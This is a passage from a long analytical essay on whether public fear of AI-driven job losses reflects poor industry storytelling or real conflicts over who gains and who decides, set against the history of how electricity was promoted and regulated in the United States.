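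The evidence on young workers is more worrying. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other occupations, after allowing for shocks that hit particular firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The losses were concentrated where AI automates work rather than assisting people with it, and excluding technology firms didn't change the result.

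In a revision with data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19% and found that it had widened steadily. They also found no widespread displacement across the economy.

The 19% is the gap between young workers' employment in exposed occupations and what it would have been if those occupations had kept pace with less exposed ones. It doesn't mean that one young worker in five has lost a job. For example, if young people's employment in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would mean that their employment in exposed jobs had fallen from 100 to about 89.

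McCrory's findings and these can both be true. Companies can shrink a junior team by not replacing people who leave, and a graduate they never hire may take a job in a shop or stay at university, neither of which adds to unemployment. Even a graduate who is out of work may not be counted as an unemployed software developer, because American statistics classify the unemployed by their last job. McCrory accepts that hiring of young people into exposed roles has weakened.

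Findings from abroad are mixed. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, while total headcount shows no discernible fall. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy.

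A general slump in youth hiring can't by itself explain the American gap, since it would affect exposed and unexposed occupations alike, but a slump that happened to fall mainly on exposed occupations could. The timing gives some reason to doubt that AI caused the gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT was released only in November of that year.

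So far, Amodei has probably been right about which workers AI would affect first but far off on how many. That justifies warning young people about the risk, but not telling them that half of entry-level jobs are about to disappear.

### The charge of "doom marketing"

Critics say the warnings are advertisements, because a claim that AI can do the work of half the junior staff in an office encourages employers to buy it and investors to pay a high price for the companies that make it. In 2025 Amodei gave his warning to Axios after spending the day on stage promoting his company's products. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the prediction about half of jobs "ridiculous" and said that chief executives who make such claims have a "God complex". He accused them of confusing jobs with tasks.

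Amodei replied on Bloomberg that he discusses remedies in every interview, and that his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* spends five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs. He blamed social media for reducing these discussions to three-second clips that look like a stunt. In the June essay he rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry about AI because they "correctly perceive that its risks are real", and he called public concern "democratic accountability working as it should".

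The reply doesn't show what his motives are, but he has proposed measures that would cost his company money. In 2025 he suggested that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models should go to the government for redistribution. Such a proposal costs the company little until lawmakers take it up, so it is only modest evidence that he is sincere.

People with no AI to sell give similar warnings. *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (Nusca, July 2026) reports on one such group. The economists' warning isn't marketing, though it could be wrong.

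Some commentators now suspect a commercial motive behind the new optimism as well. TNW, a technology news site, says it "flatters the IPO", meaning the planned share sale, and advises readers to "treat the optimism exactly as you should have treated the doom". Hutchins thinks the audience changed. He says technology reporters rewarded bold claims in 2025, whereas in 2026 executives were talking to bankers, small investors and a fed-up public. If frightening forecasts sell software to employers but put off everyone else, a company might gain from either message. The public can then learn little from its motive about which forecast to believe, and the labour market is a better guide.

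A harder objection came from The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, which answered the 2025 warning with "Then stop." Someone who believes a product will put millions out of work and keeps building it seems to owe the public more than a warning.

Amodei told Axios that nobody can stop AI's progress, but that people can still steer it. Anthropic's framework says that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to those that don't. It says Anthropic would support industry-wide rules and incentives to manage the pace of job losses if unemployment reached about 10%.

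That answer is coherent, since one company's restraint might protect few workers, but it also lets Anthropic keep selling until the damage is severe. If governments need years to act, as Amodei says, promising to back limits once unemployment reaches 10% may be too late to help many of the people he wanted to warn.

### The charge of crying wolf

Economists and politicians have forecast mass unemployment from machines before, notably in the 1930s and 1960s, and critics see the latest forecasts as another false alarm. Amodei's defenders can answer that he gave a range of one to five years, which does not end until May 2030. McCrory, who sees no crisis coming soon, concedes that if AI began to automate innovation, standard economic models allow for something like the outcome Amodei fears. In that case, past job losses would be a poor guide to future ones.

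The answer is correct, but it does more to shield the forecast from criticism than to show that it is likely. A claim that something "could" happen within five years is hard to refute before the last month, and even then the forecaster can say that the risk was real. Suleyman's original forecast was easier to check, because its 12 to 18 months end between February and August 2027.

False alarms also do harm. In the numerical example, the value of a warning depended on how often lawmakers act on one. If lawmakers remember 2025 as the year executives predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen, they may ignore a better-founded warning in 2029.

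A plan can reduce that danger by specifying in advance what should happen at each level of unemployment, as Anthropic's does. If unemployment reached about 10%, for example, unemployment benefits would automatically last longer. Lawmakers could pass such a rule without believing Amodei's forecast, because it would cost little if unemployment never rose.

The weakness is the choice of trigger. The clearest sign of harm so far is a 19% employment gap among the youngest workers in exposed jobs, which opened while national unemployment stayed near 4%. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and workers' share of national income, but its list doesn't include hiring of young people.

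## The view that people react to who gains and who decides

Some of the commentators who answered Altman's podcast pitch thought the public had understood what was on offer and didn't want it. They belong to a third camp, which holds that attitudes to AI depend on who profits from it, who loses by it and who decides how companies use it. On this view, better stories won't help much unless the terms on which AI is introduced change. For example, a claims handler whose insurer brings in AI to do half her department's work has a reason to dislike it that advertising won't remove. She might have welcomed the same software if the insurer had negotiated the change with its staff and shared the savings as a shorter working week.

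### When machines raise wages

The historical case comes from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue against a belief they call the "productivity bandwagon". Johnson describes it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* as the belief that better technology brings people higher wages, more opportunity and better health. Acemoglu said in a lecture, which Markus' Academy summarised as *Power and Progress*, that economists tend to treat this as certain because firms that want more workers have to pay more to get them.

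But firms may not want more workers. Suppose 100 people in a packing hall send out 10,000 parcels a day. The owner then installs robots, and 10 people send out 20,000. Output per worker has risen from 100 parcels to 2,000, but an eleventh worker would have almost nothing to do, so the owner has no reason to hire one, let alone offer better pay. Wages depend on how much an extra worker would add, and machines raise that amount when they make people better at their jobs or create new tasks for them. For instance, the hall might start taking custom orders that only a person with the new equipment could handle.

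Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share. If they can't strike, vote or leave, an employer can keep most of what the machines add. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of medieval watermills and windmills, which raised output. Elites took almost all the period's gains, and British peasants were no wealthier in 1300 than in 1100, according to *New book asks whether the benefits of AI will be shared widely* (Dizikes, 2023).

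English factory workers also waited a long time for higher wages. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu helps to run, says working people's incomes stagnated for the first hundred years of industrialisation. Economic historians disagree about the length of the delay, and many think wages rose sooner. Wages eventually rose a great deal, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute to political and business decisions as well as to the machines.

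Their theory predicts that AI will hurt workers where it replaces them and help them where it makes them more useful. American payroll records fit that so far, since young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assisting with them. But the theory is about wages, so it doesn't show that people resented medieval mills because the gains went to landlords. The best evidence for a link between who gains and what people resent comes from modern surveys.

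### Vision

Acemoglu and Johnson use "vision" to mean powerful people's idea of what a technology is for and what sacrifices are acceptable in pursuing it. According to notes on their book on the website Principus, a vision guides what people do and also limits what they can see.

The main example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the Frenchman who promoted the Suez Canal. He had built it at sea level, without locks, and set out to do the same in Panama, where there were mountains and deadly diseases. His company issued shares in December 1880 but raised no more than a quarter of what the canal would cost. Lesseps didn't accept the need for locks until 1887, and the Americans took over the project in 1904. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute 22,000 deaths to his hubris. His success at Suez had fixed his idea of how to build a canal and given him the reputation that persuaded others to pay for one.

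In Huang's and Ng's arguments, a story matters because it changes how the public feels about a product that already exists. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, investors, engineers and ministers also act on stories, and so determine which products get built. Funders who think AI's purpose is to do what humans do will pay for systems that replace staff, while funders who think its purpose is to make a nurse or an electrician more capable will pay for different systems. An optimist who promises abundance without work and a pessimist who warns of mass unemployment expect the machines to do the same thing, and disagree only about whether the public should look forward to it.

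In this third view, stories still have power, but the focus moves from what the public hears to what AI's builders believe. The view also holds that the ability to persuade is a kind of power, and that some people have far more of it than others.

However, it is hard to separate vision from ordinary profit-seeking. A company that sells software to replace a $60,000 salary can show customers how much they will save, and it may build that software whatever anyone believes about the purpose of AI. Profit can't explain the Panama story, because Lesseps held on to a sea-level canal for years while it was ruining his company. But one case from the 1880s doesn't show how much of today's AI investment follows from belief.

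### Progress as a force of nature

Nat Kendall-Taylor of the FrameWorks Institute thinks that people who see AI's effects as inevitable lose interest in regulating it. Critical scholars add that some people benefit from that loss of interest. Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin makes this case in detail in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), which critiques eleven common stories about AI, including the story that it will cause mass unemployment.

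Rehak asks why anyone should fear machines that take over repetitive or dangerous work. He would rather ask which groups will lose their jobs, how they can adapt and what part paid work should play in their lives. He argues that jobs rarely vanish suddenly but tend to change, leaving a few lucrative positions and a larger number of worse-paid or insecure ones, and that the unemployment rate doesn't measure this change.

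His main complaint is that people talk about AI as if it were the weather and leave out the managers who decide to cut jobs. He argues that these managers, not AI, take people's jobs because they think doing so would be more profitable, and that laws and political choices limit what they can decide. Rehak thinks leaving managers out helps companies that sell AI, as well as employers who can hold wages down because their staff are frightened. On this account, pessimistic stories can serve business, as optimistic ones can.

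Rehak describes language models as systems that recombine text and are useful for only a narrow range of tasks, a description that AI's progress has made outdated. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on that description, because the more a system can do, the more it matters who decides to use it in place of staff.

Rehak arguably makes managers sound freer than they are. A law firm that keeps all its junior staff may lose clients to a cheaper rival that doesn't. Competition is also Anthropic's reason for not slowing down alone. But a legislature or a whole industry can still make the decisions that competition makes difficult for a single firm. Even if nobody can stop AI from becoming more capable, which may well be true, it doesn't follow that an insurer has to use it to close the claims department.

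The Brookings commentary *We should all be Luddites* (2025) applies the same reasoning to talk of an AI race. It argues that whenever journalists present AI as a race between companies or countries, they hide the fact that "ordinary people have been drafted into that race without their consent". Those people's jobs, data and attention are at stake, but readers told about a race mostly want to know who is ahead.

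Employers adopted the word processor without asking typists to approve it, so the complaint about consent makes most sense as a complaint about collective consent, which people give or withhold through unions, legislatures and planning hearings. The commentary notes that zoning laws and environmental impact assessments already govern other technologies, and it proposes similar rules on how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers. People living near a proposed data centre can already object at a hearing, and many have, but most office workers have no comparable way to object.

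Brookings doesn't weigh what a country would lose by slowing down if the race is real, or offer evidence that people oppose AI because they haven't consented to it. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, which fits the argument, but they might say the same if they had been consulted and disliked the result.

### What workers stand to lose

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) provides better evidence on what drives opinion. Julian Jacobs, of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey with support from Google DeepMind. The survey used quotas rather than a random sample, and the Indian respondents, who answered online, were mostly urban graduates.

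Jacobs first asked what people value in their work. He could classify 6,224 workers by what they rated most highly:

| What the worker values most | Four countries | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 38% | 19% |
| Belonging and company at work | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 11% | 22% |

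The proportions barely changed with income, or between office and manual workers.

He then modeled the guaranteed income a person would need as compensation for leaving a job as T = M + (N₁ − N₀)/α. M is the wage, N₁ is the value of everything else the job provides, N₀ is the value of the same kinds of things in life without the job, and α is how much the person values an extra dollar. The income only has to match the wage for someone who works purely for money, but it has to be higher if the person would also lose a sense of purpose.

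To test this, the survey offered workers a guaranteed income if they would quit, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. About three-quarters accepted an offer at or below their full salary, but a fifth refused even 120%. Among those who work mainly for purpose, 23% refused, compared with 14% of those who work mainly for pay. After Jacobs accounted for the refusals, those who work for purpose wanted roughly five percentage points more of their salary to leave than those who work for pay. For an American earning $60,000, that is around $3,000 a year. The offers were hypothetical, and people may overstate their attachment to a job when they aren't turning down real money. But if the answers are roughly right, a government that replaced every lost wage would still leave some workers worse off.

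Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace their own job within ten years had milder views of its effect on their country's politics. They were also no more likely to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party. A simple theory of self-interest would not predict either result.

This seems to be partly because many of them didn't expect replacement to be a disaster. Among workers who expected AI to replace their job, 54% of those motivated by status and 44% of those motivated by purpose thought it would be good for the availability of work in their industry. Only 23% of those who worked mainly for pay agreed. Perhaps the optimists expected to move to a better job nearby.

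People who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry were much more pessimistic about its effect on politics. The link was stronger among people who valued purpose, company or status than among those who valued pay. In Britain, where Jacobs asked extra questions, workers who expected such damage were also more likely to call the political and economic system "rigged" to serve the rich and powerful.

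Jacobs stresses that these are associations and that he can't show causation. A naturally gloomy person may expect the worst from AI, employers and politicians alike. The survey also used similar questions to ask about AI's effects on industry and on politics, so some respondents may have answered both the same way out of habit, as Jacobs partly concedes. The questions about a rigged system came separately, so they are less open to that problem.

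Within those limits, the survey supports a modified version of the third view. Fear for one's own job doesn't seem to make people pessimistic about AI's political effect, but expecting one's whole occupation to suffer might. People in high-income households were less negative about that effect, as the view predicts. Danish workers were the least afraid that AI would replace them, and Denmark gives people who lose their jobs unusually generous support, but four countries are too few to show that this support explains their lower fear.

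### Nadella's social permission

Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, came close to this view when he warned at Davos about "social permission". According to GMX's *Microsoft CEO says companies will lose 'the social permission' to use energy*, he said AI must bring benefits such as better health, education and public services to keep that permission. The public grants such permission on conditions and can take it back, which makes it different from a good image.

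Nadella went further in a Wall Street Journal interview in June. He argued that "you can't say, hey, all white-collar jobs are gone" and then demand unlimited power for data centres, as quoted in The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build*. His own AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had made a very similar prediction about white-collar jobs in February. *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (Revell, 2026) reports the interview as a warning that the public won't tolerate stories about eliminating jobs, which brings Nadella partly back to the idea that the industry communicates badly.

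The interview also covered who controls AI and who captures its gains, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*. But Nadella mainly wants the gains spread among companies. In an essay that month, he argued that businesses should build AI systems around their own data and expertise instead of depending on one powerful model. Microsoft sells the tools for building such systems, and Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem*, calls one line of the essay a warning, a pitch and a map of Microsoft's preferred future. An insurer could follow Nadella's advice fully, keep control of its data and profits, and still give its claims handlers no say.

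### Gains that people overlook

The third view assumes that people can tell where their interests lie, and often they can't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI saves each of 100 million households $300 a year by making services cheaper, and costs 200,000 workers a $60,000 salary each. The country gains $30 billion and loses $12 billion. Hardly anyone notices $300 spread over a year of bills, but the people who lost their jobs know what happened, and so do their neighbours. A poll could then show a majority against AI even though it had left nearly all of them better off.

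History seems to support this objection too. Wages are much higher today than in 1800, and Jacobs writes that social scientists long dismissed fears of automation as the "Luddite fallacy" because innovation created more and better-paid jobs in the long run.

Acemoglu and Johnson reply that long-run gains can take a long time to arrive. If incomes stagnated for decades, a weaver who expected the new machines to hurt him was right about his own working life, even if later generations gained. Jacobs likewise cites research showing that digital technology raised pay for many skilled workers while wages in routine jobs stalled. People may also be reasonable to discount a gain that depends on the future generosity of an employer or government. Amodei himself has said that AI may make growth easy and redistribution hard.

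That reply works for large losses and distant gains, but not for the household that overlooks its $300. Better information could change minds there, provided people trusted whoever supplied it. But people can just as easily overlook slow harms, such as a gradual loss of bargaining power, which wouldn't show up on anyone's bills either. Correcting people's mistakes therefore wouldn't necessarily make them more favourable to AI.

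Economic interests also can't easily explain why Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans, since Democrats' jobs didn't suddenly become more exposed to it than Republicans' in 2025. The change of president is a likelier reason.

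## Whether electricity was accepted because it was well promoted

People who think AI needs a more hopeful story can point to electricity. It terrified many city dwellers in the 1880s, but two generations later hardly any American would have given it up. William Quinn, the historian of financial bubbles, counts it among the inventions that aroused both hope and fear. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that changes how they organise work. The firms that sold it promoted it for decades. If that promotion won the public over, AI companies could try the same, but a better story would help them much less if people accepted electricity because current was cheap and appliances were useful.

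Electricity companies were much more successful at getting households to buy electricity than at persuading voters to leave power stations in private hands.

### Early fear of electricity

Between 1880 and 1914, many Britons without technical training saw electricity as a threat to domestic order and welfare. Gooday's *Domesticating Electricity* (2018) traces how it entered their homes anyway. According to a review of the book for the British Society for Literature and Science (BSLS, *Gooday, Graeme, Domesticating Electricity*), sellers of electricity had to calm fears, control hazards in the home and satisfy householders' taste in decoration before they had even modest success.

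New Yorkers had more practical reasons to be afraid. Arc lamps, which were bright carbon-rod lamps, lit the main streets. Badly maintained overhead wires carried high-voltage current to them, tangled together with telegraph, telephone and burglar-alarm lines. When a wire snapped in wind or ice, it could whip across the street, throwing sparks. From 1884 the city tried to make companies bury their wires, but businessmen such as Jay Gould, head of the telegraph company Western Union, won injunctions against the rules, according to a history published by the City University of New York.

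Some of the fear came from a commercial rival. Thomas Edison's company sold direct current at low voltage and ran its cables underground. From 1886 George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which transformers could step up to a high voltage to send it cheaply over long distances, then step down again for use indoors. In what historians call the war of the currents, Edison argued that alternating current was deadly. Harold Brown, a largely self-taught engineer, made the same argument and in 1888 killed dogs with alternating current in front of an audience in New York. The New York Sun's *Mayor Grant Right*, printed on 10 October 1889, reports that Edison agreed with the mayor, Hugh Grant, that no insulation could make the city's wires safe.

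The next day a Western Union lineman, John Feeks, died while working above a lunchtime crowd near the city's courthouse, and his body hung burning in the wires. Clarke, a journalist in the crowd, told Edison in *Letter from Joseph Ignatius Constantine Clarke* that the death had focused public feeling against the "live" wires, and that a comment from Edison would now be "most opportune". He offered to send someone to collect it.

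Grant ordered the companies to shut off every high-voltage arc lamp. On 14 October more than a thousand lights went dark, and *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) calls this the nation's first blackout. People became afraid to touch electric doorbells or put a key in a lock, some threw out their telephones, and building owners cut the wires that crossed their roofs, according to *The Accidental Electrocution of John Feeks* on h2g2. Users write that website, so these details need some caution. The companies won one more injunction, but once they lost it, city crews chopped down miles of wire. Brush, a main supplier of arc lighting, laid off its men, and the city made plans to go back to gas.

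In *Fearing electricity*, Sullivan (1995) argues that enthusiasm and pessimism were closely linked in the late 19th century, and that most New Yorkers found they couldn't give electricity up. They believed new technology would improve society but worried that they had no control over its pace or direction. Many Americans now tell pollsters something similar about AI. President Benjamin Harrison and his wife also had mixed attitudes. When the Edison company wired the White House in 1891, they kept the lights but had the staff work the switches, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

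In 1889, New York City dealt with residents' fear of electricity by removing the danger rather than by persuasion. The mayor turned off the current, and the city removed the wires that had been killing people. Feeks's death let officials enforce a safety rule that companies had blocked in court for five years, and customers could then have electric light without dangerous wires overhead.

### How companies and governments sold it

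Edison showed his lighting system at an international exposition in Paris in 1881, a year before his first commercial power station opened in Manhattan. In 1893, less than four years after Feeks died, Westinghouse lit the world's fair in Chicago with alternating current, and millions of visitors saw it working. Shops, theatres and main avenues displayed electric light more permanently. Jonnes describes how proud New Yorkers were of their brightly lit streets throughout the 1880s, while the wires overhead were killing people.

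Women did much of the persuading in private houses. Gooday credits "female expertise" with turning electric light from a technical possibility into something families would live with. Engineers' wives showed how well a house could run on it, fashionable hostesses took it up, and middle-class families copied them. This is probably the best evidence for the view that hopeful stories win acceptance, because in this account people accepted a technology for social reasons as much as practical ones. But dinner guests could also judge for themselves, by seeing the lamp burn safely over the table and asking the hostess what it was like to live with.

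By the 1920s American firms were opening furnished model homes full of appliances and aiming much of their advertising at women. General Electric told women in one advertisement that anyone doing work a small motor could do was working for three cents an hour. The grandest promotion was Light's Golden Jubilee, an October 1929 celebration of the fiftieth anniversary of Edison's lamp. General Electric sponsored it, the public relations adviser Edward Bernays helped publicise it, and the Post Office issued a stamp. It came too late to have won people over to electric light. A newspaper item of the time, *An Electrical Nation*, gives a government estimate that 62% of Americans already lived in wired homes at the end of 1928. The Jubilee could do more for the industry's reputation, which was then in trouble in Washington.

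The federal government later ran a sales campaign of its own. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), which made cheap loans to farmers' cooperatives to build their own power lines. *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* (2017), an essay by the historian Jonathon Free in *Technology's Stories*, describes how the agency then persuaded farmers to use the electricity. Its booklets advised them to forget electric toasters and start with everyday jobs around the house and barn, and cited a study that credited electric light with cutting almost two hours a day from a farmer's indoor chores, compared with gas lamps. Agents also toured the country with a tent show, where men looked at milking machines and a 10-horsepower motor while women studied electric cooking and laundry. More than 400,000 people had attended by the end of 1940.

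Free argues that access to a technology doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and that changes in how a society gets its energy often depend on aggressive efforts to create demand. But besides promoting electricity, the REA's agents could arrange cheap, long-term loans for wiring and appliances, and the government lender behind the loans made manufacturers redesign their products to cut the price. The lender claimed to have halved the cost of one Westinghouse cooker by making the company remove the fancy parts.

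### What price explains and what promotion explains

The best way to compare the two is to look at adoption alongside price. A kilowatt-hour is enough electricity to run a 100-watt bulb for ten hours. In 1923, a household in Wichita, Kansas, that used ten kilowatt-hours in a month paid a dollar. That is a dime per kilowatt-hour, or about $1.39 in today's money, compared with roughly 12 cents there now, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly. Adoption on farms differed from adoption in cities. In about 1923, 5% of farms had electricity, according to O'Malley's *Private Utility Propaganda and the Creation of Wisconsin REA News* (1991), and nearly 100% had it by 1960, according to Lewis and Severnini's *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*.

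| Year | US homes with electricity | US farms with electricity | Average household price per kilowatt-hour, in money of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1882 | 59 customers in Manhattan | none | 24 cents |
| About 1900 | no figure | no figure | just under 17 cents |
| 1907 | 8% | no figure | no figure |
| About 1923 | no figure | 5% | 10 cents (Wichita only) |
| 1932 | 67% | 11% | 5.6 cents |
| 1940–41 | 79% | 35% | 3.7 cents |
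| 1950 | no figure | nearly 80% | about 3 cents |
| 1960 | no figure | nearly 100% | no figure |

The price of electricity fell by about two-thirds between 1900 and 1932, while prices in general rose by around 60%, so the real fall was nearer four-fifths. Adoption rose as electricity got cheaper, as a simple economic explanation would predict. But promotion also grew over those decades, so the national figures can't separate its effect from that of price.

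The gap between town and country is better evidence of what drove adoption. In 1932, more than 80% of urban homes had electricity, but only 11% of farms did. Farm families could read the same magazines and hear the same radio programmes as anyone else, but their obstacle was getting a power line. Connecting and wiring a rural home cost a company $1,000 to $1,500, according to O'Malley, and the company usually wanted the customer to pay for the extension up front and guarantee a minimum monthly bill.

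The private industry did promote electricity to farmers. In 1923 it formed a committee on electricity in agriculture, which spent more than $2 million over the next decade on research, experiments and advertising. By 1935 the share of farms with electricity had risen from 5% to 11%. That year Hudson Reed, an engineer with a Philadelphia utility, told an industry convention that widespread demand for electricity on farms existed only in the imagination of the farmers' champions. After the REA's loans arrived, the number of electrified farm homes doubled within five years, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013). The figures in the table imply a somewhat faster rise.

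This isn't a clean experiment, because the Depression sharply reduced farm incomes in the early 1930s and the REA sent out salesmen along with its loans. But the demand Reed couldn't see appeared very quickly once somebody offered to build the lines on terms farmers could afford.

Promotion also affected the price. A power line costs about the same to maintain however much electricity a family uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a line to one farm costs $40 a year and that generating each kilowatt-hour costs another 2 cents. If the family uses 200 kilowatt-hours a year, the cooperative's cost is 22 cents per kilowatt-hour. If an agent persuades the family to buy a pump and a refrigerator, and its use rises to 1,000, the cost falls to 6 cents. The REA made this argument to its members, and private companies used the same logic when they charged less per unit to households that used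 more. A salesman could therefore make electricity cheaper for everyone on the line, and the lower price would attract people no salesman had visited.

People who had electricity also kept using it in hard times. Between 1929 and 1932 American industry cut its use by 23%, but homes raised theirs from 9.8 to 11.9 billion kilowatt-hours, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*. By 1940 household use had doubled from its 1932 level. Families who were short of money kept paying for electricity, so they presumably found it useful. Price and access probably explain most of the timing of household adoption, while promotion is more likely to explain how much electricity homes used afterwards.

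### The campaign against public ownership

The industry's political campaign grew out of an old argument about who should own the power stations. Running two sets of wires down every street makes little sense, so whoever supplies a town tends to have a monopoly. Supporters of public ownership said that a private monopolist could in effect tax every citizen, and would bribe councillors to protect that privilege. Their opponents answered that politicians would fill a public company with friends and relatives, underpay its managers and run it at a loss. Nye, in *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication*, thinks either case could appeal to most Americans, so debaters argued about actual towns and what people there paid.

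State regulation was a compromise that part of the industry had asked for. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, urged his fellow executives in 1898 to accept state control of their rates in return for exclusive rights to supply a city. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin set up state commissions in 1907, and more than 20 other states quickly followed. Insull reasoned that a company with a protected territory could borrow cheaply, and that a town would have less reason to buy out a regulated supplier.

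The National Electric Light Association (NELA) was the trade association of the private power companies, which generated about 90% of the country's electricity. Nye confuses it with the National Electric Lamp Association, a different body with the same initials, when he calls it a former General Electric holding company. General Electric was nonetheless deeply involved in NELA. The company's chairman sat on NELA's publication committee, and its president helped distribute 33,000 copies of one pamphlet.

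Insull supplied the model for the campaign. His Illinois Committee on Public Utility Information sent a weekly news service to 900 newspapers in the state, and it boasted that they printed an average of 5,000 column-inches of its material word for word every month. NELA spread the method through 27 bureaus covering all 48 states. A publicity agency in Oregon, which reportedly earned $84,000 a year from the utilities, sent its newsletter to more than 13,000 country papers. In 1923 Missouri newspapers printed the equivalent of 334 pages of the industry's material without saying where it came from. Some of it was letters to the editor, many of them written by publicity staff and then signed by prominent local people.

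Nye thinks the material was persuasive because its origin was hidden. Readers discount what they recognise as a paid advertisement, but the same words from a neighbour with no apparent stake seem like an honest opinion. Nye compares the effect to a circus horse that seems to do arithmetic but is following its trainer's cues.

Other parts of the campaign were easier to see:

- **Speakers.** Charles Ripley of General Electric gave his illustrated lecture "The Romance of Power" more than 100 times in four months from September 1927, to Rotary clubs, engineers and schools. NELA then made fifty sets of his 104 slides and trained other lecturers to use them.
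- **Schools.** The utilities worked to get unfriendly textbooks out of schools and libraries and to replace them with their own. They paid professors to write studies, hired college students for the summer, and sponsored scholarships and essay contests.
- **Household bills.** Bruce Barton, one of the best-known advertising men in the country, wrote leaflets for companies to enclose with their bills. In 1926 NELA spent $199,000 on printing his booklets.

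The campaign also included falsehoods. In 1926 NELA paid for a report on Ontario, which had the largest public power system in North America, and sent it out without putting its name on it. The author, a professor at the University of Minnesota, concluded that farmers in Ontario got no cheaper electricity than farmers in the United States, when they actually paid about 40% as much. Every member of Congress received a copy. When asked how to campaign against a senator who favoured public ownership, one member of the Illinois committee advised against reasoning and proposed to "pin the Bolshevik idea on my opponent".

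NELA's budget for this work rose from just over $500,000 in 1923 to more than $1 million in 1928. Its members, the local utilities, spent far more. The Federal Trade Commission found that they put about 1.5% of their revenue into advertising and public relations, which came to more than $25 million in 1927. O'Malley adds that customers paid for it through their bills. She was writing for the national association of rural electric cooperatives, longtime opponents of the private companies, but her main figures come from the Commission's investigation.

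### The inquiry and the laws of the 1930s

The Senate ordered that investigation in 1928. The Commission was an unlikely choice to lead an attack on big business, because many commentators have dismissed the Commission of those years as timid. *The William Humphrey and Abram Myers Years* (Winerman and Kovacic, 2011) disputes that charge but describes a Commission divided by internal quarrels in the later 1920s.

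The promotion of electricity was certainly thorough. The Federal Trade Commission (1935) reported that by September 1935 its staff had taken about 48,000 typewritten pages of testimony and 6,400 exhibits in its investigation. When someone at a hearing asked a utility representative whether his organisation had neglected any method of publicity, he answered, "Only one that I know of, and that's skywriting." The commissioners concluded that probably no earlier publicity campaign, except possibly wartime government drives, had matched this one in scale and planning. Embarrassed by the investigation, NELA's members replaced it in 1933 with the Edison Electric Institute.

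Congress then passed most of what the industry had spent a decade trying to prevent. In 1933 it created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that generates and sells power across seven southeastern states. In 1935 the Public Utility Holding Company Act put the industry's holding companies, which owned controlling shares in other companies, under federal control. In the late 1920s the 16 largest had controlled more than three-quarters of American electricity generation. Congress made the REA permanent in 1936.

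Historians who describe the campaign are cautious about saying that its exposure caused these laws, and the evidence differs from law to law. Congress had already passed bills in 1928 and 1931 for public operation of the government's dam at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, but Presidents Coolidge and Hoover blocked them. The campaign had therefore failed to keep Congress from supporting public operation even when NELA was spending most freely, and the change of president mattered more to the creation of the Tennessee Valley Authority than the scandal did.

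The Commission's link to the Holding Company Act is closer, because its final reports gave Congress recommendations on holding companies. But most of the inquiry concerned the companies' finances, and Insull's own group had collapsed in 1932, ruining many small investors. The collapse would have brought demands for a law even if no one had planted letters in newspapers.

O'Malley traces the REA to farmers' frustration with private power companies. In 1934 the two main farm organisations gave up on the companies and asked the government for help. The REA's first head still invited the industry to plan how to spend the agency's $100 million. Industry leaders asked for another $125 million, wanted to serve only the most populous rural areas, and proposed high rates.

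The exposure probably hurt the industry by making it easier to attack. Roosevelt denounced the utilities' propaganda as lies in a campaign speech in Portland, Oregon, in September 1932, which he could hardly have done without the Commission's hearings. But many voters may have heard little about the hearings. *The Nation*, a left-leaning magazine, complained in 1928 that few newspapers outside the Hearst chain were covering the story properly.

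Other writers think the campaign succeeded. DeSmog's *How the Electric Utilities Industry Created One of the 'Largest' Propaganda Campaigns*, an opinion piece, praises *The Big Myth*, in which Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that NELA helped teach Americans to distrust government. The piece adds that private ownership had been relatively rare in the United States until then, and that investor-owned companies served 72% of customers by 2017. The claim about rarity is wrong if ownership is measured by output, because private companies generated about 92% of US electricity in 1900 and 94% in 1932. Their share fell after the 1930s laws, to roughly 81% in 1950.

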